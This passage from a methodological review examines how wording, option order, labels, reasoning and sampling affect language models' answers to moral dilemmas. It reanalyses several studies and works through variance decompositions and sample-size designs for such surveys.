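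The result depends on how the question is flipped. Approving and opposing are not exact opposites, because someone with mixed feelings might say yes to both and someone neutral might say no to both. Huang repeated the experiment on three models with questions that name the two actions, which for Maria would be "Should Maria say nothing?" and "Should Maria tell her friend?" Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 with all three sets of labels, and none of these values was clearly different from zero. The headline figure of +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to approve/oppose questions, and a survey that asks what someone should do may not have this problem.

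Neutrality is a poor explanation for Sonnet 4.5 answering "no" to both questions. A neutral model would still reject both when the answers are letters, but Sonnet's verdict attachment in that format was close to zero. Naming the two actions should have reduced a bias caused by neutrality, but the yes/no bias grew slightly, from −0.91 to −0.96.

Neutral labels can also bias the verdict. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 had a pull of −0.32 between A and B, meaning it chose B about 66 percent of the time, but almost no pull between 1 and 2 (+0.01). Position effects also vary by model and format. In the yes/no questions, the two Gemini models leaned towards the first option and the Claude models with sizeable position effects leaned towards the last, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's pull changed direction when letters replaced the words. A correction developed for one format may therefore make the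 results worse in another.

Reasoning removed much of the word and position bias. Sonnet 4.5's yes/no bias moved 0.70 towards zero when it reasoned before answering. Luna's stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every reasoning setting, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22. Measuring only the yes/no bias would have missed this effect of reasoning on Luna.

### How a decided dilemma hides a bias

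To find out whether a model is truly unaffected by the format, Huang measured its stance without relying on two-way choices, using its ratings of how acceptable each course of action was. The rating stance, θ, is the average rating of one course minus that of the other, with both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If a model gave Maria's silence 6 out of 10 and telling the friend 5, θ would be 0.1.

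Huang varied the scale, the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable", for a total of 24 versions. A model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across versions, depending on the model. This is much less than the largest yes/no bias, so the ratings are a reasonable reference, although format affects them too.

For a flip pair, the curve that Huang fitted to the ratings and the two-way choices is

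log-odds of p₊ = (θ + m) / s and log-odds of p₋ = (θ − m) / s.

The susceptibility, m, measures how far the format moves the model's tipping point, in the same units as the ratings. The second parameter, s, measures how gradually the verdict rate rises as θ grows. Huang calls it decisiveness, though a smaller s means a more decisive model. All the calls used a temperature of 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so s depends on more than temperature.

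With θ = 0.1, m = 0.28 and s = 0.45, the formulas reproduce the invented rates of 0.7 and 0.4. The table shows the bias the formulas predict for other dilemmas, and for a second invented model with the same susceptibility but a much smaller s.

| Rating stance θ | Bias if s = 0.45 | Bias if s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

The format moves both invented models' tipping points by the same amount. On the near-tie, the decisive model reverses its verdict almost completely when the order changes. On the one-sided dilemma, both of its rates are so close to 1 that the bias no longer shows, an effect called saturation. The decisive model would therefore look less biased than the other model in a survey of one-sided dilemmas and more biased in a survey of close ones.

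Three of Huang's configurations had small word and position biases, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a large susceptibility would have shown. Its fitted value for the word was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. It still had a format effect, with a verdict attachment of +0.22. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas, and its fitted curves suggest a strong pull towards "no" that was hidden on the other fifteen. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive, with an s of 0.03, that the data provide little information about its susceptibility.

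Huang also tested the fit on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, and fixed the predictions before looking at the two-way answers. The predicted average biases were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for the position, and the observed ones were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and their correlations with the results were 0.20 and 0.39. For position, the average bias from the old dilemmas would have been a more accurate prediction. The curve explains well why biases shrink on one-sided dilemmas, but researchers can't yet rely on it to correct the answer to a particular dilemma.

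### Verdicts in the model's own words

A more radical solution is to leave out the answer options. Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, and a second language model recorded which course of action they chose in each reply. The models committed to one course in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies they both scored, and disagreed only on whether the model had committed to a course.

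Huang correlated the free-text verdicts with the ratings across dilemmas, separately for each of 21 configurations, and found a median correlation of 0.87. The free-text verdicts had the same median correlation with the stances from the yes/no and letter questions after averaging over the flipped versions. Three different methods therefore put the dilemmas in much the same order, which would be surprising if the models' answers depended mainly on the format.

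A correlation of 0.87 still leaves about a quarter of the variance between dilemmas unshared (1 − 0.87² = 0.24), and correlations don't measure differences in average level. Wording can also affect free-text answers, because someone has to phrase the request.

### How much eighteen dilemmas can show

Huang's confidence intervals treat the dilemmas as a sample, and each interval is calculated from at most 18 of them. The 1.35 million calls make the rates for these dilemmas precise, but more calls cannot show how a model would answer other dilemmas. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow. In Huang's simulation, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 90 percent of the time on average, and only 63 percent in the worst case.

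Format effects clearly exist. Of the 276 effects in Huang's main comparison, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, while chance alone would produce about 14. Small individual effects are less reliable, and under a stricter test three of the 23 configurations had no clear effect. The dilemmas are also well known and may have been in the models' training data, so new ones might produce larger or smaller biases.

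### What balancing the orders leaves in

Some current studies of moral judgment routinely present both orders. Wasson and colleagues did so for every pair of wrongs. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of the wrongs or the places where its choices contradicted one another. In one of Grok's rankings, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad. The researchers read the models' probabilities directly, so sampling noise cannot explain these changes.

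However, the number of rankings that change is weak evidence of the typical size of the effect. A ranking of seven wrongs depends on 21 comparisons, and it changes if option order moves a single close comparison across 0.5. The reversal in Grok's ranking is better evidence of a large effect.

Other researchers keep a single format on purpose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet answered exactly the questions that people had answered in earlier studies. The researchers recognised that position and labels could bias the answers, but kept the format for their main analysis so that they could compare the models directly with people, and checked for biases separately. Using identical prompts is fair only if the format affects people and models alike, and Cheung and colleagues found a yes-no bias in models that their human participants did not have. Oh and Demberg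 (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers.

A researcher can balance the orders without extra calls by splitting 20 draws into ten for each order. The position effect then raises the verdict rate in one half and lowers it in the other, and the two shifts cancel in the average if they are equal on the probability scale. With five options, moving the last option to the front for each new prompt puts every option in every position once over five prompts.

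In most surveys A always comes first, as in the prompts about whether Maria should tell her friend. Swapping the options therefore also swaps their letters, so averaging over both orders cancels any preference for a letter or a position but cannot separate the two. In Huang's letter questions, Opus 5 with reasoning off had a preference of 0.32 for B and 0.09 for the first option. If the two simply add up, a survey with A always first would show a bias of about 0.24 towards the last option, even though the model slightly preferred the first position.

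Balancing option orders and letters does not remove the effect of verdict attachment unless the researcher also flips the question. Suppose a model's stance on Maria's silence is 0.1 and its verdict attachment is 0.42, like Luna's. If every prompt asks whether the model approves, the approval rate will be (1 + 0.1 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.76, instead of the 0.55 its stance alone would give. Averaging over opposite questions removes this error if the questions really are opposites.

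Even a fully balanced average can understate how firmly a model leans. The decisive invented model, with θ = 0.1 and s = 0.10, would have a verdict rate of 0.73 if the format had no effect. With a susceptibility of 0.28, its rates under the two orders are 0.98 and 0.14, which average to 0.56. The average is still on the correct side of 0.5, but it makes a clear leaning look like near-indifference. It also doesn't match the rate under either order, and a person who asks the question sees only one order.

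## Which source of variation is largest

Most of the effects described so far come from separate studies with different models, dilemmas and measures, so comparing their sizes can't show which source of variation matters more. A ranking requires a study that makes several kinds of change to the same material. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, the largest such study of moral verdicts, retelling a story or changing the instructions altered far more verdicts than resampling did. Small edits had a much weaker effect, though probably a real one.

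### Several changes to the same posts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent each of 2,939 unaltered Reddit posts three times to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven altered versions of every post, and each of the four models judged each version once. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Three versions made surface edits, deleting a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant sentence. Two retold the whole post, one in the first person without Reddit's slang and one in the third person about "the main person". The other six added a persuasive and possibly relevant line, such as the narrator's remark that most people thought they had overreacted.

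On a smaller sample, the researchers also changed the instructions. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt (a separate part of the input where developers put standing instructions), or left them out.

For the altered posts, a flip is a verdict that differs from the most common of the three verdicts on the original.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
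|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions | 10.8% |
| Retelling in first or third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 55.0% |

The noise floor averaged 8.3 percent and ranged from 3.9 to 13.4 percent across models. The evidence is weak both for the researchers' conclusion that surface edits are largely within the noise and for their conclusion that the choice of instructions matters most.

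### Are small edits within the noise?

The floor is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip compares one verdict with the most common of three. These measures differ even if an edit does nothing. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the model gives one of them at a rate of 0.9, with or without the edit. Three draws then fail to be unanimous 27 percent of the time. The majority of three is the likelier verdict with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, so one more draw differs from the majority with probability

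0.972 × 0.1 + 0.028 × 0.9 = 0.122.

An edit with no effect would still produce 12 percent flips, but the noise floor is 27 percent. An edit that doubled the flips to 24 percent would fall below that floor and look like noise, so the comparison is too lenient.

The floor is 1.5 times the expected flip rate when the model is evenly split, and almost three times that rate when it is nearly certain. Resampling alone should therefore cause a flip rate between one third and two thirds of each published floor.

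| Model | Published floor | Flips expected from resampling | Flips after surface edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3 to 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1 to 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3 to 6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5 to 8.9% | 8.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8 to 5.5% | 7.5% |

With five possible verdicts, the upper ends could be higher, but only slightly, because three runs rarely gave three different verdicts. The researchers dropped only 40 posts because all three runs disagreed.

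GPT-4.1 and Claude flipped their verdicts more often than even the published floor for resampling. Qwen's flip rate was above the range expected from resampling, and only DeepSeek's flips could come from resampling alone. The published range of "4 to 13 percent" combines steady and unsteady models, which makes the average flip rate of 7.5 percent look unremarkable. Across all four models, surface edits changed about 2 to 5 percent of verdicts beyond those that resampling would change. Each model judged almost 9,000 edited posts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference.

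Some of these verdict changes may be reasonable, because the surface edits can change a post's content as well as its wording. One deletion removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three models changed their verdicts. In the check of 100 altered posts, one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, with almost no overlap, so even people find it hard to say which details are irrelevant.

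A matched floor would need one more call per post, to get a fourth verdict on the original and compare it with the most common of the first three. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could already calculate this floor for 200 posts, because they drew fifteen verdicts on each.

### What the retellings changed

Resampling alone can't explain why 24.3 percent of verdicts flipped after retelling. Retelling changed roughly five to ten times as many verdicts as surface edits did, after subtracting the flips expected from resampling in both cases.

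Point of view may not be the main reason verdicts flipped. The first-person version, which keeps the original posts' perspective, flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person version. The first-person version removes references to Reddit and ends with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question, "Am I the asshole?"

The instructions changed too. For an original post, the model was told the forum's name and given its five verdict acronyms. For a retold post, it was told to analyse an ethical dilemma and choose from labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". The 24.3 percent therefore combines the effects of changing the story text, the instructions and the labels. To separate them, a researcher could test the original story with the new instructions and labels, and the retold story with the old ones.

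The five-way verdict also makes the flip rate higher than it would be for a yes/no question. About 45 percent of the flips after retelling didn't change whether the narrator was blamed, for example when the verdict moved from "narrator at fault" to "all at fault". Of the rest, which were about 13 percent of all verdicts on retold posts, 1,852 changed from not blaming the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 changed the other way. These changes mostly cancel, so retelling changes the share of verdicts that blame the narrator by less than 3 percentage points.

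### Moving the instructions

The figures for changed instructions come from 100 unaltered posts, which the researchers chose so that GPT-4.1's first verdicts were spread evenly over four categories. In the full set, "other at fault" accounts for 55.6 percent of verdicts and is by far the most stable. The alterations to the posts flipped 8.9 percent of these verdicts, compared with 54.0 percent of "no one at fault" verdicts. (The paper must calculate these two rates on a different basis from its overall flip rate of 12.4 percent, because its rates by verdict cannot average less than 18 percent. The ordering is still clear.)

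The smaller sample therefore contains a larger share of fragile posts than the full set. Because it was chosen using a single run, it also includes some posts on which GPT-4.1 gave a rare verdict by chance. A new call would often give a different verdict on those posts, whatever the instructions. On an ordinary mix of posts, moving the instructions or asking for the explanation first would probably flip fewer than 22 percent of verdicts. These changes may well matter less than retelling.

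The claim that instructions matter most rests mainly on the 55 percent of flips without instructions. In that condition the models gave free-form advice, and GPT-4.1 mini decided which of the five verdicts each reply implied. On 59 test replies, it agreed with one human rater only 48 percent of the time and with another only 56 percent, while the two humans agreed with each other 68 percent of the time. Classification errors could account for many of the flips.

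The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2 percent with the standard instructions to 9.2 percent without any. GPT-4.1 mini labeled 21 percent of the replies given without instructions as "no verdict", more than the human raters would have, but this can't account for the whole drop. Even if all of those replies had blamed only the narrator, the share would have reached only 30 percent.

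The ranking also depends on the model. Retelling flipped twice as many of Claude's verdicts as moving the instructions did, but fewer than half as many of GPT-4.1's. Moving the instructions flipped 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude's. With 100 posts per model, the 95 percent margins are about 10 and 6 points, so the difference is real, although the choice of posts probably raised GPT-4.1's figure.

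Reasoning made little difference here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of written instructions on 69.2 percent of texts with reasoning on and 67.8 percent with it off. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so on 61.3 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for V3. Huang found that reasoning greatly reduced word and position biases in some newer models, so this result may not apply to those models or to every kind of prompt change.

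### What each study can separate

No published study appears to have estimated the effects of sampling, wording and order on moral verdicts together. Scherrer and colleagues came close with a design that would support separate estimates for sampling, order and response form, but they reported a single figure for all differences between prompts and did not reword the scenarios.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compared four versions of a trolley-problem prompt, one with a reversed order, using 100 calls per version. It found gaps of 69 to 100 percentage points. If two equally weighted prompts have rates that differ by d, the variance between them is d²/4. The total variance cannot exceed 0.25, so the choice of prompt explains at least a fraction d² of the total variance, which is 48 percent for a gap of 69 points.

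*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) asked models to choose between actions that represent different moral values, such as fairness and loyalty. For each question, it picked a rephrasing and an option order at random. This prevents one phrasing or order from dominating the average, but it leaves no way to tell how much of the variation came from phrasing and how much from order.

| Study | What it varied | What it can separate | What stays mixed or untested |
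|---|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Draws, edits, retellings, instructions | Resampling from edits, with a matched floor | Story text from instructions and labels in retellings; option order |
| Libert and colleagues | Draws, paraphrases | Sampling from wording | Option order |
| Madur | Three draws, two wordings | Reversals of the majority verdict | Sampling from wording |
| Li and colleagues | Four draws, one paraphrase per prompt | Average shift from rewording | Shifts on single prompts; option order |
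| Huang | Repeats, question form, labels, order | Sampling, word and position | Wording of the stories |
| Scherrer and colleagues | Draws, response form, order | Sampling from all prompt differences | Order from response form, as reported; wording of the stories |
| *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* | Draws, four prompt versions | Sampling from the choice of prompt | General effects of wording and order |
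| *From Stability to Inconsistency* | Rephrasing and order, both at random | Neither | All sources |

The missing experiment would need only 10,000 calls per model to test 100 dilemmas with five paraphrases of each, both orders, and ten draws for each combination. That is less than 1 percent of the number of calls Huang made in total.

### Shares from other tasks

Researchers have published full decompositions of the variation for other kinds of question, but not for moral verdicts. Those results cannot establish which source is largest for moral verdicts, though they do show how much the answer can vary.

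*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered standard test questions in ways that should not change the correct answer, such as typos, extra quotation marks and paraphrases. For most downloadable models, about half of the variance in whether answers were correct came from differences between versions of the same question, and the rest came from differences between questions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, differences between versions accounted for over 25 percent.

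Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are upper bounds, because they ran each version only once. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the version, all its variance comes from sampling, but this method would attribute nearly all of it to the prompt.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle. They gave each model ten prompts and collected 100 replies to each prompt.

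| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model by prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The same 12,000 replies therefore make the prompt look important or almost irrelevant, depending on what the researchers score.

**Rating other texts.** Hardy and Kim found that prompting strategy contributed little to the variance in ratings of mathematics lessons, compared with the other sources. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models rate answers, summaries and conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across five runs of an unchanged prompt, agreement was 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7. Across five paraphrases at the near-zero temperature, it averaged 0.40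 in the breakdown by judging task. Rewording the prompt thus reduced agreement about as much as raising the temperature.

### Why the shares differ

Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributes 2.7 percent to them on the same questions. Both figures can be right because they are shares with different numerators and denominators.

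One reason is that the studies changed prompts in different ways. Messing kept the answer format fixed, while Romanou and colleagues included typos and padding, which lowered accuracy much more than paraphrases did. The worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points, and the worst kind of paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. Five of Haase and colleagues' ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as asking the model to act as a highly creative person, so a large share of variation from prompts in that study mostly means that the strategies worked.

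Sampling's share of the variation also depends on what the total includes. Haase and colleagues include differences between models, which a survey of one model doesn't have. Without those differences, sampling's share rises from 11 to 18 percent for originality and from 34 to 69 percent for the number of ideas.

Each source's share of the variance also depends on whether it is calculated for single verdicts or averages. In the invented table about Maria's silence, sampling's share falls from 77 percent for a single verdict to 3 percent for rates based on 100 draws per prompt, because sampling variance shrinks from 0.19 to 0.0019 while the variance between prompts stays at 0.0575. The first figure applies to someone who asks a chat assistant once, and the second to a researcher who compares prompts after sampling each one many times. Messing's 2.7 percent describes the average score over a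 whole test, while *Brittlebench* describes single answers.

Lowering the temperature reduces the variance from sampling and increases the variance from prompts, as the invented table showed at a temperature of zero. At 0.4, the temperature van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, sampling's share of the variance of single verdicts in that table would fall from 77 to 50 percent with the same model and prompts.

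The scale has a smaller effect in this example. A log-odds model usually gives each draw the same variance, π²/3, or about 3.29. The variance between the eight invented prompts is 1.55 in log-odds, so the prompts account for 1.55 / (1.55 + 3.29), or 32 percent, of the total variance, compared with 23 percent on the probability scale.

The mix of dilemmas can change the shares far more. In an imagined survey, one dilemma in ten behaves like Maria's in the invented table. The rest are obvious, and half of these have a rate of 0.99 on every prompt while the other half have a rate of 0.01. The total variance of a single verdict is 0.25, and the prompts contribute a tenth of 0.0575. Prompts therefore account for 2.3 percent of the variance, sampling for 11 percent and differences between dilemmas for 87 percent. The obvious dilemmas have reduced the prompt share to a tenth of its former size,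 even though the model is just as sensitive to wording and order on the hard ones.

Near-ties between verdicts also increase flips unrelated to any edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that posts with more varied verdicts across repeated runs flipped more often when they altered the text. The body of the paper reports correlations of 0.23 to 0.49, but the abstract reports 0.37 to 0.71. They infer that the edits change the verdict in ambiguous cases. At a normalized entropy of 0.4 (where 1 means an even split over all five verdicts), their fitted flip rates were 35 to 55 percent. If a post receives only two different verdicts, that entropy corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35, and two runs on the unaltered post would disagree 45 percent of the time. Resampling alone may therefore explain the flips on those posts.

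## How many wordings and draws are enough

A researcher who has estimated how much wording and sampling each add to the variance can predict a survey's precision before running it. In generalizability theory, this calculation is called a D-study. For a claim about a single dilemma, it supports using many wordings with a few draws each.

### Precision for one dilemma

Suppose she writes W wordings of Maria's story, presents each in both orders and makes R draws per order, for a total of 2WR calls. She estimates the stance by averaging the W wording means. Each mean misses the stance partly because the wording has its own verdict rate, which adds the wording variance, and partly because it is based on only 2R draws, which adds the sampling variance divided by 2R. Order adds no error, because both orders count equally in every mean. Averaging W independent means divides the total by W:

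error variance = wording variance / W + sampling variance / (2WR).

The standard error is the square root of this. The invented table, read as ten draws per prompt, gave a wording variance of 0.033 and a sampling variance of 0.211. Here is what those two numbers imply for different ways of spending 100 calls:

| Wordings | Draws per order | Wording part | Sampling part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
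| 1 | 50 | 0.0330 | 0.0021 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.0165 | 0.0021 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0066 | 0.0021 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0021 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0021 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.05 |

The sampling part is the same in every row because every design makes 100 draws. Only the wording part changes, so if new wordings take no effort to write, a call with a new wording is always more useful than another call with an old one. One draw per order gives almost no information about any particular wording, but the researcher only wants the average across wordings. A single draw is an unbiased estimate of its underlying rate, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out for tests of AI agents.

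Extra draws cannot make up for too few wordings. A standard error of 0.05 means an error variance of 0.0025, and the wording part alone, 0.033 / W, stays within that only if W is at least 0.033 / 0.0025 = 13.2. She therefore needs at least 14 wordings however many draws she makes, and more than 14 if the number of draws is to be practical.

| Draws per order | Wordings for a standard error of 0.05 | Total calls |
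|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 112 |
| 2 | 35 | 140 |
| 5 | 22 | 220 |
| 10 | 18 | 360 |
| 53 | 14 | 1,484 |

Real models can need more or fewer wordings. In Libert and colleagues' experiment, the paraphrases of the privacy dilemma had a standard deviation of about 22 points for Llama 3.3, so the minimum is 20 wordings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the sales dilemma, the standard deviation was 13 points, so the minimum is 7. The experiment's 100 draws per paraphrase were enough to measure each paraphrase well, but using only five paraphrases left an error of about 10 points in Llama's average stance at a given level of stakes.

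The precision she needs depends on the claim. The stance in the invented table is 0.55. To show that the model finds Maria's silence permissible more often than not, she needs a standard error of about 0.025, so that 0.55 lies two standard errors above an even split. With five draws per order, that takes 87 wordings. If the stance were 0.8 and the variances were the same, three wordings would be enough, although she couldn't tell from three wordings how large her standard error was.

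### When a wording costs more than a call

Someone has to write each wording and check that it keeps the facts, so wordings are rarely free. Let a checked wording cost as much as c calls. The whole study then costs W(c + 2R). Multiplying this cost by the error variance removes W:

cost × error variance = (c + 2R) × (wording variance + sampling variance / 2R).

The best R makes this product as small as possible. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on R: 2R × wording variance, which rises with R, and c × sampling variance / 2R, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

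2R = √(c × sampling variance / wording variance).

If a checked wording costs as much as 20 calls, the best 2R is √(20 × 0.211 / 0.033) = 11.3, or about six draws per order. The best R is about one if a wording costs as much as a single call, and about 13 if it costs as much as 100 calls.

She doesn't need to know the cost exactly. With c = 20, three to ten draws per order cost at most 10 percent more than the optimum for the same precision. One draw per order costs 88 percent more, and fifty cost 2.6 times as much.

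Language models can write the paraphrases quickly, so most of the work is in checking them. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 test tasks and checked about 5,000 of the rewrites by hand. They accepted 90 percent for one set of tasks and 84 percent for the other, so a researcher would have to generate 11 or 12 to get ten usable ones. They concluded that checking by hand is unnecessary.

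That conclusion is risky for moral dilemmas, where a small addition can change the case. If 15 percent of the paraphrases contain a slip that moves the verdict rate 10 points in the same direction, the estimated stance will be off by 1.5 points, and adding more unchecked paraphrases will not reduce this error.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, used ten paraphrases per query and found that this was enough for a stable estimate of how much a model's performance varied. They reviewed and revised every paraphrase by hand. They reworded whole user queries instead of general instructions, which is closer to rewording a moral story. Ten paraphrases may still be too few for a precise average, since ten wordings leave a standard error of at least 0.057 in the invented example.

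### From one dilemma to a survey

A survey usually puts many dilemmas to the model with a few shared instructions. Let it have N dilemmas and T instruction templates, which are instructions with a gap for the dilemma. The researcher sends every dilemma with every template in both orders and makes R draws of each prompt. In the earlier equation for the verdict rate, D was a dilemma's own effect, I was the shift that comes with an instruction, and DI was the instruction's extra effect on a particular dilemma. The survey average contains N different values of D, T values of I, NT values of DI and 2NTR draws, so

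error variance = σ²(D)/N + σ²(I)/T + σ²(DI)/(NT) + sampling variance/(2NTR).

The formula divides the template variance, σ²(I), only by T, so increasing the number of dilemmas from ten to a thousand does not reduce this part of the error.

The first term counts as error if the researcher wants to generalize to other dilemmas of the same kind, but it drops out if she reports only the average over the N dilemmas she used.

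The designs below show how the terms trade off. They assume invented components of 0.04 for D, 0.003 for I and 0.03 for DI, with the same sampling variance of 0.211. The two wording components, I and DI, add up to the earlier 0.033. Each design uses 1,000 calls, with one draw per order.

| Dilemmas | Templates | Standard error for these dilemmas (points) | Standard error for all such dilemmas (points) |
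|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 25 | 20 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.8 | 6.6 |

A researcher making a claim about all such dilemmas should compare σ²(D)/N with σ²(I)/T, then add dilemmas if the first term is larger or templates if the second is. With 500 dilemmas and one template, the terms are 0.00008 and 0.003, so adding dilemmas would barely help. With 25 dilemmas and 20 templates, they are 0.0016 and 0.00015, so adding dilemmas would help far more than adding templates. If the claim is only about the chosen dilemmas, extra templates keep helping.

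A claim about one dilemma in the survey is much harder to support, because the other dilemmas do not directly reduce its error variance, which is (0.033 / T) + 0.211 / (2TR). In the design with 100 dilemmas and five templates, the standard error is 3.6 points for the average and 17 points for each dilemma. The survey could support a statement about the model's general leniency, but not a list of the dilemmas on which the model is most lenient.

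If the researcher rewords the stories instead, with W paraphrases per dilemma, the formula divides the paraphrase variance by NW. For 100 dilemmas with a paraphrase variance of 0.033, one paraphrase each reduces this part of the error to 1.8 points. Money is then usually better spent on new dilemmas or templates than on a second paraphrase, unless all the paraphrases share a slant.

### Using many templates without crossing them all

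Evaluating a model over many phrasings is called multi-prompt evaluation, and researchers developed it for tests with correct answers. Mizrahi and colleagues argued for it using 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks. They averaged more than 200 instruction templates per task and ran each template on only 100 randomly chosen questions to limit the computation.

Changing the template often changed which model ranked first. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one template and ninth with another of the same meaning. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one model by 28 percent and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46 percent. These models are old, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to current ones.

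Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing a summary that fits the purpose. A company that will use one fixed prompt may care about a model's best result, while the model's developer may care about how steady its results are. A moral survey has no answer key, so it has no best result, but the average and spread are still meaningful.

Measuring the spread over 100 templates would normally take 100 full runs. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that needs far fewer. It assumes that

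log-odds of a correct answer = template effect − question difficulty.

The researchers run a small share of the template–question pairs and use logistic regression to estimate each template's effect and each question's difficulty. Each result helps to estimate both, so the fitted model can predict the results for the pairs they didn't run. They then calculate each template's score from its observed and predicted results.

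The same idea works for verdicts. Suppose the log-odds of "permissible" for Maria's silence are 1 with an average template, and one template lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on other dilemmas. The predicted log-odds for Maria's silence with that template are 0.5, which is a "permissible" rate of 0.62, even if nobody has tried the two together.

PromptEval builds each pair by taking one of the templates with the fewest runs so far and, from the questions not yet paired with it, choosing one of the least used. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates with the number of calls normally needed to evaluate two. It therefore ran each template on about 2 percent of the questions.

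PromptEval has two limitations for moral surveys. Its basic formula has no interaction between template and dilemma, so it assumes that a template shifts the log-odds equally in every dilemma. If that is false, its prediction for a particular dilemma can be badly wrong. It also can't use results from other dilemmas to estimate a paraphrase's effect when each story has its own paraphrases, because a paraphrase of Maria's story never appears with another dilemma.

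If the researcher only wants the survey average, she can use the balanced choice of pairs without the statistical model. In the invented survey, she could spend the same 1,000 calls on 500 dilemmas and 50 templates, sending each dilemma with just one template in both orders. Each template would then cover ten dilemmas, and the error variance would be

0.04/500 + 0.003/50 + 0.03/500 + 0.211/1,000 = 0.00041.

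The standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the best crossed design in the table. But she learns almost nothing about single dilemmas and can't separate a dilemma's own effect from its interaction with the one template used for it. She therefore needs a smaller, crossed experiment to estimate the variance components.

She also can't pick a few typical wordings on one model and reuse them for the others. For each of seven models, Cao and colleagues ranked the paraphrases of each query by how well the model did on them. Agreement between the models' rankings averaged only 0.24, where 0 is none and 1 is complete.

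### Projected designs for safety ratings and MMLU

Messing's D-study of language models is the most detailed so far. In the April 2026 version of his paper, he models each score as the sum of an overall mean, the effects of item, prompt, temperature and model, their pairwise interactions, and a residual. For one model at one temperature, his error formula has the same form as the one for a survey, with items in place of dilemmas, but he adds two terms for how the item and prompt effects vary with temperature.

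He first applied it to safety ratings. Four models had each answered 36 risky requests, on topics such as violent crime and self-harm. After he dropped three refusals, 141 answers remained. Three other language models judged each answer safe or unsafe, using five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The 50,760 calls cost about 12 dollars.

| Source of variance in single ratings | Share |
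|---|---|
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers | 44.2% |
| Sampling and other residual variation | 28.5% |
| Differences between answers in the same hazard category | 17.9% |
| Differences between hazard categories | 4.2% |
| Wording affecting particular answers | 4.0% |
| Everything else, including the general effect of wording | 1.2% |

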